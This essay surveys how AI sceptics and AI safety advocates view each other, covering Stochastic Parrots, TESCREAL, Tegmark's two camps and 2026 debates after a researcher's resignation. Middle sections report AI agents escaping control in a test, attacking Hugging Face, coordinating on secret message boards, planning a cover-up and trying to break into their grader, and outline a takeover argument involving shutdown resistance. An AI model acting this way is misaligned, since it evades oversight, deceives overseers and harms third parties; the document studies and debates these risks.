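# How AI Sceptics and AI Safety Advocates See Each Other, and What Worries They Share

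## Who the AI sceptics and the AI safety advocates are

AI safety advocates are researchers, campaigners and funders who worry mainly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The gravest version of that worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI sceptics doubt what AI companies claim about their products. Both groups criticise the AI industry, and each often regards the other as part of the problem.

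Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the safety movement to two main roots. One is LessWrong, an online forum where one of the most upvoted posts ever is Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could match people at most intellectual work) will kill everyone. The other is effective altruism, a philosophy and social network devoted to using evidence and reason to do the most good, together with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recently renamed Coefficient Giving. Justen warns that people in the safety movement still disagree vastly with one another.

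The sceptics have no comparable shared home, and the word "sceptic" covers at least three kinds of doubt. A capability sceptic thinks AI systems are much less able than their makers claim, or will not improve as forecasters expect. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, is the best-known example. An extinction-risk sceptic thinks an AI-caused catastrophe for humanity is very unlikely, whatever they think of AI's usefulness. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, are examples. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024) describes them as liking AI for some purposes, warning against it for others, such as predicting who will become a criminal, and wanting governments to regulate it as they do other technologies. An industry critic, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed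 AI Research Institute (DAIR), objects to how companies build, own and use AI, whatever its abilities. Their concerns may include labour, art, bias, energy or concentrated power. Many people fit two or all three of these descriptions. Industry critics also overlap with, but are not the same group as, researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI.

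The word "sceptic" has two nearly opposite meanings in debates about AI, so someone who fears that AI will take every job and cause human extinction is a sceptic in one sense but not in the other. Effective altruists use it for people who doubt that advanced AI poses a catastrophic or existential risk, which is the definition in the EA Forum's *AI skepticism* entry. Forecasting researchers who compare "sceptics" with "concerned" experts mean much the same. Commentators on opinion polls use it for people who distrust AI or expect it to do harm. The AI Daily Brief's *The Rise of the Anti-AI Movement* (2026), the notes to a podcast about AI, supports its claim that Americans are "skeptical" partly with a YouGov poll in which 58% did not trust AI and 63% expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

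Some people who doubt AI's abilities also avoid calling themselves sceptics. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who does use the name, has sat in policy and legal discussions where people questioned what AI could do, but apologised for sounding like sceptics and insisted they were not. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) suspects they did this because apologising made them more credible.

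### How capable, and how harmful

How capable AI is, or will become, is a separate question from how much harm it does, or will do. People easily confuse the two, as they did in a quarrel in December 2024.

In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, technology journalist Casey Newton sorted AI's critics into two camps. External critics, who write on social networks and in newsletters, think AI is "fake and sucks". Internal critics, who work at the AI companies or study the models, think it is "real and dangerous". Newton wrote the piece soon after attending the Curve, a Berkeley conference for engineers, safety researchers, academics and former officials.

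Newton described the "fake and sucks" case as an argument about large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT. In this view, the models do not understand concepts as people do, making them bigger has begun to bring smaller gains, and the flaw is inherent, so investors will probably never get their money back. Newton answered that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users at the time and that technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year. He also reported that GPT-4 correctly answered all the test questions Marcus had used to show the failings of the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Marcus replied that newer models had trained on the published examples and still got slight variations wrong.

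Newton's labels leave no room for someone who thinks AI is both overrated and dangerous, as Marcus does. In his reply, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus pointed out that a system with no grasp of facts can still produce propaganda and deepfakes, and that the military could pick targets with a system that makes things up. He expected AGI to arrive eventually, though not just by enlarging language models, and he wanted work on a global treaty to start at once because treaties take about a decade. Newton had partly conceded the point in his original essay, where he wrote that Marcus does not exactly say AI is fake and that the problem was the comfort other people take from Marcus's arguments. Marcus fairly complained that Newton did not name these people.

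Views on how capable AI is and how much harm it does combine into four positions. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rates both capability and harm high. At the 2023 Munk Debate, a public debate on AI and existential risk, he and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research threatens humanity's existence. Marcus thinks language models are not very capable but do serious harm. Yann LeCun, who like Bengio has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has said that language models "suck", and Marcus criticises him for playing down AI's risks. The fourth group thinks AI is enormously powerful and its problems are fixable. The presenter of The AI Daily Brief, who belongs to this group, thinks the capability sceptics do the most economic harm of any critics because they encourage people to ignore AI and fall behind. He treats the other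 complaints as problems for the industry to solve.

| | Harm is small or manageable | Harm is serious |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is, or soon will be, very capable** | The AI Daily Brief | Max Tegmark |
| **Today's AI is much less capable than claimed** | Yann LeCun | Gary Marcus |

The grid is crude, and its main omission is time. Marcus and LeCun both think AGI is possible through new scientific ideas, so their place in the bottom row reflects their view of language models and reveals little about what they expect by 2040. The right-hand column also mixes very different harms. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, would share Marcus's cell, but their book, *The AI Con*, sets out to expose the exploitation and power-grabs that they believe AI hype conceals. When a critic accused such writers of "denialism", Bender and Hanna replied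 in their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that whether AI is "a thing" is the wrong conversation, and that they puncture the hype so that people can see the harms.

People from different camps can also agree on a single question. LeCun's team-mate at the Munk Debate was Melanie Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute researcher who studies how far language models fall short of human reasoning. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* divides the field into "doomers", "boosters" and "realists". In that scheme, LeCun was a booster and Mitchell a realist, allied only on the question of extinction.

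Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and counts himself a sceptic, had a different complaint, that Newton had misidentified both the sceptics and their beliefs. Riley listed the sceptics by wing. Willison (2024), a programmer who found himself on the list and thought the description fair, counted at least nine wings. Cognitive scientists such as Mitchell doubt that language models can reason or form abstractions well. Linguists and neuroscientists use the same models in their research but deny that fluent text amounts to understanding. Writers such as Ted Chiang defend human art, and teachers fear that students will leave the effort of thinking to AI. Gebru and Bender belong to a "DAIR wing" that sees AI as the latest tool of old forms of oppression.

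Riley asked, for each of eight of these groups, whether its members think AI is fake or that it sucks. The answer was no for seven of them and "kind of" for the "neo-Luddite wing", which includes the journalists Ed Zitron and Brian Merchant. Riley had also pressed Newton on Bluesky to name sceptics other than Marcus, and Newton named Zitron and the newsletter Pivot to AI, both from that wing.

Riley has the stronger case about who the sceptics are, but his list comes from two years of acquaintance with the movement, and he says it describes only the movement as he perceives it. Nobody in the dispute did a count. Newton may still be right to worry about readers who are waiting for the bubble to burst, even if few prominent sceptics tell them to wait.

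By February 2026, The AI Daily Brief was listing nine kinds of anti-AI sentiment in the wider public. Safety advocates and capability sceptics made up two of them, and others included opposition to data centres, fears for children and anger on behalf of artists. The podcast described worry about jobs as by far the biggest.

### From "Stochastic Parrots" to "TESCREAL"

The quarrel is older than ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had grown too big. The largest had gone from 340 million adjustable parameters to 1.6 trillion in about two years. They worried about the energy used in training and about who would suffer the environmental harm. They also argued that text scraped from the internet over-represents the views of people who already dominate it, and that developers were gathering more text than anyone could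 document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is best known for arguing that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without reference to their meaning, as the title's parrots suggest, and that human readers supply a meaning that is not there. Safety advocates now dispute this by pointing to what later models can do. Most of the paper's other criticisms would hold even if that argument failed, because a model that understood language would still use electricity and learn from an unrepresentative sample of people. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, was then co-leading Google's Ethical AI team, and she and the company came into dispute over it.

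In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its support, and the researchers who wrote that paper were displeased. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

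Three days after the letter, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. They objected to nearly everything else. They wrote that the signatories were worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while ignoring three problems already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media flooding the world, and power becoming concentrated in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, and called it a dangerous ideology.

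Gebru and colleagues also argued that writing about AI as if it had a mind leads people to trust its output and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machine. They asked for laws that would make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce, and they wanted gig workers, artists and migrants at the "digital border" to have a say. Someone could agree with all of this without taking a view on whether AI will ever be dangerous in the way the letter's signatories feared.

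A second statement followed two months later. Its single sentence called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Because the heads of the leading laboratories had signed, an industry critic could easily see safety advocates and AI companies as one group. By September, the security expert Bruce Schneier saw three factions. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier (2023) wrote that they mostly promoted their own views as if no others existed, and that they were fighting over control and power as much as over AI.

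In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a paper setting out the theory behind a term they already used, "TESCREAL". It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as a single bundle of movements with shared origins. Several of these movements look forward to remaking human beings or spreading them through space; the rationalists are the community around LessWrong. According to the summary on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, Gebru and Torres claim that the drive to build AGI has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist among the people building it, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Their argument concerns where an idea came from and whom it serves, so even if they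 have the history right, it leaves open whether an advanced AI system would be dangerous.

### The split among safety advocates

The bundle also groups people who want opposite things. In October 2025, Tegmark, a safety advocate whose institute had published the pause letter, divided safety advocates into two camps over superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark, 2025). Camp A would race to build it safely, on the reasoning that someone will build it anyway, because of capitalism or China or a lack of regulation, so it is better that "we" get there first. Camp B would not race at all, because the result could be uncontrollable, or could end in tyranny or extinction. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines, with no sale before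 independent experts have approved the product.

Tegmark observed that Altman and Hassabis could sign the 2023 extinction statement because people in either camp could. A new statement that month called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. Tegmark offered it to the chief executive of every leading American AI company, and none signed. That is decent evidence of where the chief executives stand, but he had only his own impressions of the movement as a whole. The user who copied *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* to the Effective Altruism Forum went further and concluded, "with dismay", that most of effective altruism is in Camp A.

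Many commenters on Tegmark's essay disliked the title more than the distinction. They argued that asking people to pick a side turns a range of opinions into two hostile groups. One cited climate change in the United States, where public doubt grew even as the evidence mounted. A defender of the essay replied that the camps have incompatible goals, and that the old alliance had hidden this.

Other commenters fitted neither camp. One wanted to push for global coordination while also preparing for the AI race to go ahead anyway, and saw no reason for a relatively responsible company to stop alone. Another participant called this middle position "fake", saying that most people who claim to hold it end up supporting the race. A researcher at OpenAI refused to sign the new statement because superintelligence has no agreed definition and a ban would probably drive the work into secrecy.

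*Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), a reply posted within days, described the camps instead as two jobs that one person can favour at once. The first is to get governments to stop the race, and the second is to make superintelligence go as well as possible if they fail. The writer, who was pessimistic about controlling such systems, thought far more money was going into the second job. The writer also feared that demanding people choose sides would push sincere safety researchers closer to colleagues who want to win the race for status.

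Camp B is itself divided between people who would build superintelligence once they knew how to do it safely and people who would never build it. One of Tegmark's commenters could think of nobody in the "never" group, and another suggested that its best-known member was Émile Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL paper.

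## What sceptics say about AI safety advocates

Sceptics make four main charges against safety advocates: that warnings of extinction work as advertising for AI companies, that they distract from harms already happening, that they lack evidence or a stated mechanism, and that they serve an ideology or its funders. All four were familiar by 2023. Sceptics raised them all again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and publicly warned about what the industry was building.

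### The warnings of September 2026

Coxon wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He said both were racing towards a self-improving superintelligence, that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), publicly agreed. *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026) quotes a post in which Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

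The posts followed alarming disclosures by AI companies. In late July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A month later METR, an AI safety organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate, published a 91-page report. Futrelle (2026) recounts in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that about 1,200 agents had planned the attack, and then a cover-up, on secret message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta admitted to smaller incidents of the same kind.

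A few days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as the one at OpenAI might take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, then agreeing on common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. He said that "pacing" did not mean halting.

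Sceptics disliked all this for different reasons. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against people who called him a Democratic operative or an entry-level employee. Marcus thought Coxon was a useful witness to what people inside the two companies believe, and he accepted that AI already causes harm and poses many real risks. He rejected only the prediction of extinction and the movement he holds responsible for it.

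Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. A week later, he retreated considerably in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), writing that he did not doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, took no position on the danger. He argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be true and still sell the product.

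The campaign Pull the Plug was the least charitable about motives. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on its website, Jones (2026) dismissed the predictions as self-promotion. But in the same article Jones wrote that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and called this threat "very real". Jones's complaint is that exaggeration makes people stop listening, a worry a safety advocate could share.

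### Extinction as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a company's claims about how powerful its product is and spreads them by reacting with alarm. Seymour thinks the extinction warnings are a pure case, because they make the work seem more important to investors than anything else and give the companies a reason to carry on, since if conscientious people do not build the technology, bad ones will. Serazio makes the point by joking that software that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some emails. Jones adds that companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the newspaper coverage.

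Leigh Phillips answered from the left in the same magazine, a day after Seymour. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) concedes that anyone who remembers the excitement over cryptocurrency and the Metaverse has reason to be suspicious. But Phillips argues that the boy who cried wolf doesn't teach us that there are no wolves, and that people should examine the evidence for each alarm and stay ready to change their minds.

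Phillips's reply addresses whether the warnings are true, but not why people make them. If the warnings are a deliberate sales pitch, as sceptics charge, we would expect them to come from people who stand to profit, the companies to encourage them, and nobody to push them far enough to bring on expensive regulation.

This version of the criticism fits people who leave AI companies less well. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon quit Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, and that he told her he had nothing left to gain from raising its valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, however, so he would gain from his own frightening posts if such posts raise the value of AI companies in general. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Within days of Coxon's resignation, two more researchers,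 one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, said they were leaving for METR.

Hubinger fits the charge better. He still works for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Seymour describes his statement as officially sanctioned. But Hubinger also said publicly that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem, which would be unusual in a sales pitch.

The companies' other behaviour is mixed evidence for the claim that they use safety fears to sell AI. Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the American financial regulator in 2024 that the company was using restrictive agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns with the authorities. A company that thought such concerns sold its product would have had little reason to do that. Serazio's own research on advertising also fits his argument poorly. He studied more than seventy AI commercials, and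 the ones he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. Perhaps the companies talk about catastrophe to investors and everyday uses to consumers, but showing that would require evidence of what they tell investors.

Support for binding rules is harder to interpret. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complained that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself and that every one of his proposals happened to benefit Anthropic. In late November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Amodei also warned in the essay that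 big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

A company would probably not go that far just to sell its product, but it might do so to hold back competitors. Jones raises this suspicion of regulatory capture, in which a company backs rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Karpf had already noted that Anthropic wanted the government to mandate tests that Anthropic was carrying out anyway. The timing is also ambiguous, because Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress and some legislation had become more likely regardless of what Amodei wrote.

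Support for a rule that hurts Anthropic more than anyone else would be better evidence. The speed limit might qualify, since Karpf himself thought Anthropic was winning the race, but a limit on everyone can also protect the leader. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and in November he again opposed a general pause. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, though this is his own account.

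The alarm has caused the industry serious political trouble. After the Hugging Face revelations, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime. Coxon's resignation led to new demands in Washington. Karpf wants the Federal Trade Commission to hold the companies liable for the harm their products do. A company would not seek these results through marketing, but Anthropic had not delayed its share sale in response to any of them, which is Karpf's best evidence that it puts its business ahead of its fears.

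The claim that the warnings are meant to sell AI therefore fits these facts badly. The milder claim, that the warnings help sell AI whatever anyone intends, is consistent with all of these facts, but only because it predicts so few of them. Supporting it would require evidence that warnings increase investment. Marcus says venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone predicts doom, but he gives no figures. Serazio observes that hundreds of billions of dollars have arrived since the pause letter of 2023, but that doesn't show that the letter attracted the money.

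### Distraction from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention or resources away from present harms. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic adds that exaggerating what AI can do contributes to present harms, because it has encouraged armies and hospitals to use systems that are not ready and has made people who do not know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes.

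The most careful reply comes from the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They noticed that sceptics mostly make their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and rarely in academic papers. They wrote out three popular arguments, each as premises and a conclusion, and checked the premises. They warn that individual critics may not hold any of the arguments in exactly this form.

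The first premise of their Distraction Argument is that talk of existential risk has the four effects listed in the table below. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
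|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry | Not necessarily. Money can go to both kinds of problem |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask for self-regulation | Partly. Academics, politicians and civil society also take part | Probably not. Executives already had power and money | It could, but companies in many industries do this |
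| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Little evidence. Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline | Unlikely. OpenAI allegedly tried to keep its staff quiet about risks | Somewhat, if companies also played down current harms |
| Politicians write laws for future AI | Little evidence. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs | Unlikely. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed others on deepfakes | In principle |

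On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum. Worry about a very large risk can lead people to look at many smaller ones on the way to it. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about present harms might work on removing biased and toxic text from training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, which is weaker than saying it is false. Experiments have since tested the claim on readers.

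Two of their answers look weaker in 2026. ChatGPT may explain the investment boom that began in late 2022, but it doesn't explain the founding of OpenAI. Seymour points out that fear of a dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding the company in 2015, as a competitor to DeepMind. In that case, talk of extinction did help bring money into AI before ChatGPT existed.

The fourth effect has also become easier to find. Swoboda and colleagues drew their examples of legislation from 2023 and 2024, when politicians were busy with deepfakes and bias. The Sanders and Casar bill and Amodei's five principles are mainly about AI more advanced than today's. But neither takes anything away from laws on deepfakes, so they still don't show that discussing future AI leads politicians to neglect present harms.

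### No evidence and no mechanism

After Coxon's posts, Nathan Robinson, the publisher of a left-wing American magazine, asked, "What's the mechanism?" Jones asked the same question and said that Coxon had given little detail and no evidence. Shultz, a journalist who generally doubts that AI is a viable business, wanted to know what Coxon had seen during his four months at Anthropic. But Shultz admitted that he was wavering because an AI system had just helped to solve a famous mathematical problem.

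Some sceptics also question the expertise of the people giving the warnings. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists assume the people who make a technology must know best what it will do. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter was astonished but asked no follow-up question. Marcus agrees that knowing how to build language models does not make someone an expert on how the world works, and he thinks people who in effect predict a war between humans and machines know nothing about war.

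Marcus presses hardest for an explanation of how machines' motives and intelligence would lead to the death of every human being. He doesn't believe that today's systems are superintelligent or want to take over, but he says that even if machines were, did, and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how everyone would die. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its explanation weak.

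Safety advocates do have a mechanism, and Swoboda and colleagues set it out in steps.

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to become gold, and then could not eat.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gathers resources, so a capable AI is likely to pursue those things whatever else it wants.
3. A system that can improve its own intelligence may get better at improving itself, and so become far more capable in a short time.
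4. When people notice that something is wrong and try to switch it off or change its goals, it resists, because being switched off or changed would defeat those goals.
5. By then it can plan and persuade better than they can, so they lose.

A second route is for malicious people to use AI to design weapons, which could happen without an AI rebelling. Researchers have shown that a system built to find medicines could produce thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known.

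Seymour disputes the second and fourth steps. He argues that a language model is a fixed mathematical function that somebody runs over and over, and that it has no more goals than a thermostat does. He says researchers describe it as wanting things because this predicts its behaviour well, then slip into treating those wants as real causes that can produce further wants, such as wanting to survive.

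Futrelle may be right about what goes on inside the model, but the danger does not depend on it, just as a thermostat can heat a room without wanting anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated with one another, went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Even if, as Futrelle says, they felt nothing and only acted as if they did, the harm to the company was the same.

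The summer's incidents also contradict the claim that there is no evidence at all. Jones wrote in October that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, but Amodei had already reported that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that later swarms would hide their tracks better.

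None of this amounts to extinction. The agents at OpenAI showed no superhuman intelligence, nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Amodei forecasts that a stronger swarm might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a much smaller catastrophe than the one Hubinger described. Hubinger gives a number in his post but doesn't show how he reached it. Marcus is right that the step from losing control of AI to human extinction is the least supported part of the case. But his demand is narrower than the worry, because a permanent takeover that left most people alive would also count as an existential catastrophe on the usual definition.

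Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two more arguments that accept that AI poses some danger but deny that this calls for special work on superintelligence. The Argument from Human Frailty runs as follows.

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if people are careless, ignorant, selfish or otherwise fallible.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. Therefore people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing the failings that matter.
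4. There are good reasons to do that anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 hold, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover.

The philosophers do not dispute the second and fourth steps but reject the other two premises. They challenge the first by imagining scattered researchers who each behave sensibly but whose results combine into something dangerous. A defender can say that failing to coordinate is also a frailty, but then every technological accident is due to frailty and the premise is uninformative. The fifth step does not follow, because people may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings would matter most. They also question whether humans can overcome their failings well enough, since Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one set of leading experts must be badly wrong.

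The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument appeals to common sense. Steven Pinker, a psychologist and extinction-risk sceptic, gave its shortest version in an earlier book when he wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. The checkpoints argument has three premises.

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
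2. These include the decision to build it, giving it control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have the opportunity to step in.

On this argument, people can prevent the disaster by choosing well. Swoboda and colleagues agree that choices matter, and note that the 2023 pause letter was an attempt to use the first checkpoint. They doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack its way to weapons, copy itself to many places and prepare for a shutdown before anyone attempted one.

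That reply proves less than it seems to, because those abilities come largely from defining superintelligence as far better than humans at nearly everything. Marcus wants somebody to show that intelligence gives that much power in the physical world. The objection to the first checkpoint is stronger. People would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, although abilities often appear in new models unexpectedly, and then competitors would have to hold back together. No leading laboratory joined the pause in 2023. By September 2026 some of their chief executives were asking for a slowdown, but Amodei still thinks that stopping altogether is infeasible.

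### Ideology and funders

The last charge is about whom the safety movement serves. The TESCREAL paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres gives the fullest theoretical version, tracing the ambition to build AGI to eugenics. The critics of September 2026 focused more on money and social ties. Seymour places Amodei close to effective altruism and describes a subculture that has long enjoyed trading estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe. Ball thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions only they can understand, and has come to believe it. Marcus estimates that "Doomers" have raised close to a billion dollars or more, and says none of the safety work they have sponsored has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. He thinks their main achievement has been to make OpenAI and Anthropic richer and more powerful.

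Karpf turns this into a practical objection, the one safety advocates most need to answer. He believes Amodei is sincere but asks who would pay the outside evaluators Amodei wants to seat in Anthropic's offices. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn, they will soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money will come from funders with a stake in the company. Karpf adds that the AI safety community is very small. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed, and quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

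One reply is that a motive does not settle whether a claim is true. A tobacco company's studies deserve suspicion, but someone still has to read them to judge whether they are right. Another is that many people giving the warning have no obvious stake in the companies. Academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives. Sanders is not paid by Silicon Valley, and neither Phillips nor Futrelle writes for a magazine that is friendly to it.

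Safety advocates also criticise their most powerful member, Dario Amodei. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on the safety side, went through Amodei's legislative proposals one by one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei keeps asserting, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

These replies do little to answer Karpf's objection about evaluators. He noted that supervisors inside banks have power only because governments require them to be there. Amodei's November proposal to write embedded evaluators into law partly addresses this, but it does not settle who pays them or where they work next. The same questions apply, on a smaller scale, to the scholars who assess the debate. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper by Swoboda and colleagues, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Readers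 who suspect bias can check that paper's premises one at a time, but they cannot do the same with an estimate posted on X of a 10% chance of extinction.

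## What AI safety advocates say about sceptics

Safety advocates, whom sceptics accuse of believing AI companies' advertising, think sceptics have not looked closely at the products. In their view, sceptics deny what AI can already do, which leaves the public unprepared for what it will do next. They also complain that the political left has given up its influence over the technology by refusing to take it seriously.

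### The charge of denial

Dan Kagan-Kans made all of these complaints in February 2026, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. He quoted writers in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, all left-leaning American magazines, who made much the same claim, that a chatbot strings together likely words without understanding them. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology writer, calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". In autumn 2025 N+1 predicted that the AI bubble would burst and that AI's improvement would stall. Within weeks, companies released Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Kagan-Kans thinks made AI capable of changing daily life.

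Kagan-Kans compares this with climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds like proof that it can't be warming the planet. He argues that people treat "it just predicts the next word" the same way, taking a rough description of the mechanism as proof that the effects must be small. He is right about the logic, but the two groups have nearly opposite political aims. Climate deniers mostly wanted governments to leave oil companies alone, whereas the researchers who coined "stochastic parrot" want stricter laws for AI companies.

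In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Yascha Mounk finds three kinds of denial in the press. Some articles call AI incompetent, some call it a mere pattern-matcher, and some say its economic impact is overstated. Mounk thinks anyone who has used a chatbot knows that the charge of incompetence is false, though he admits that chatbots invent quotations when they can't find real ones. He answers the complaint about pattern-matching by saying that a machine that does weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world however it does it. He concedes to economists that the promised productivity gains have yet to appear, and attributes the delay to the time firms and hospitals need to reorganise. He may well be right, but his charge of denial is weaker here, because an economist can wait for the data without being in denial.

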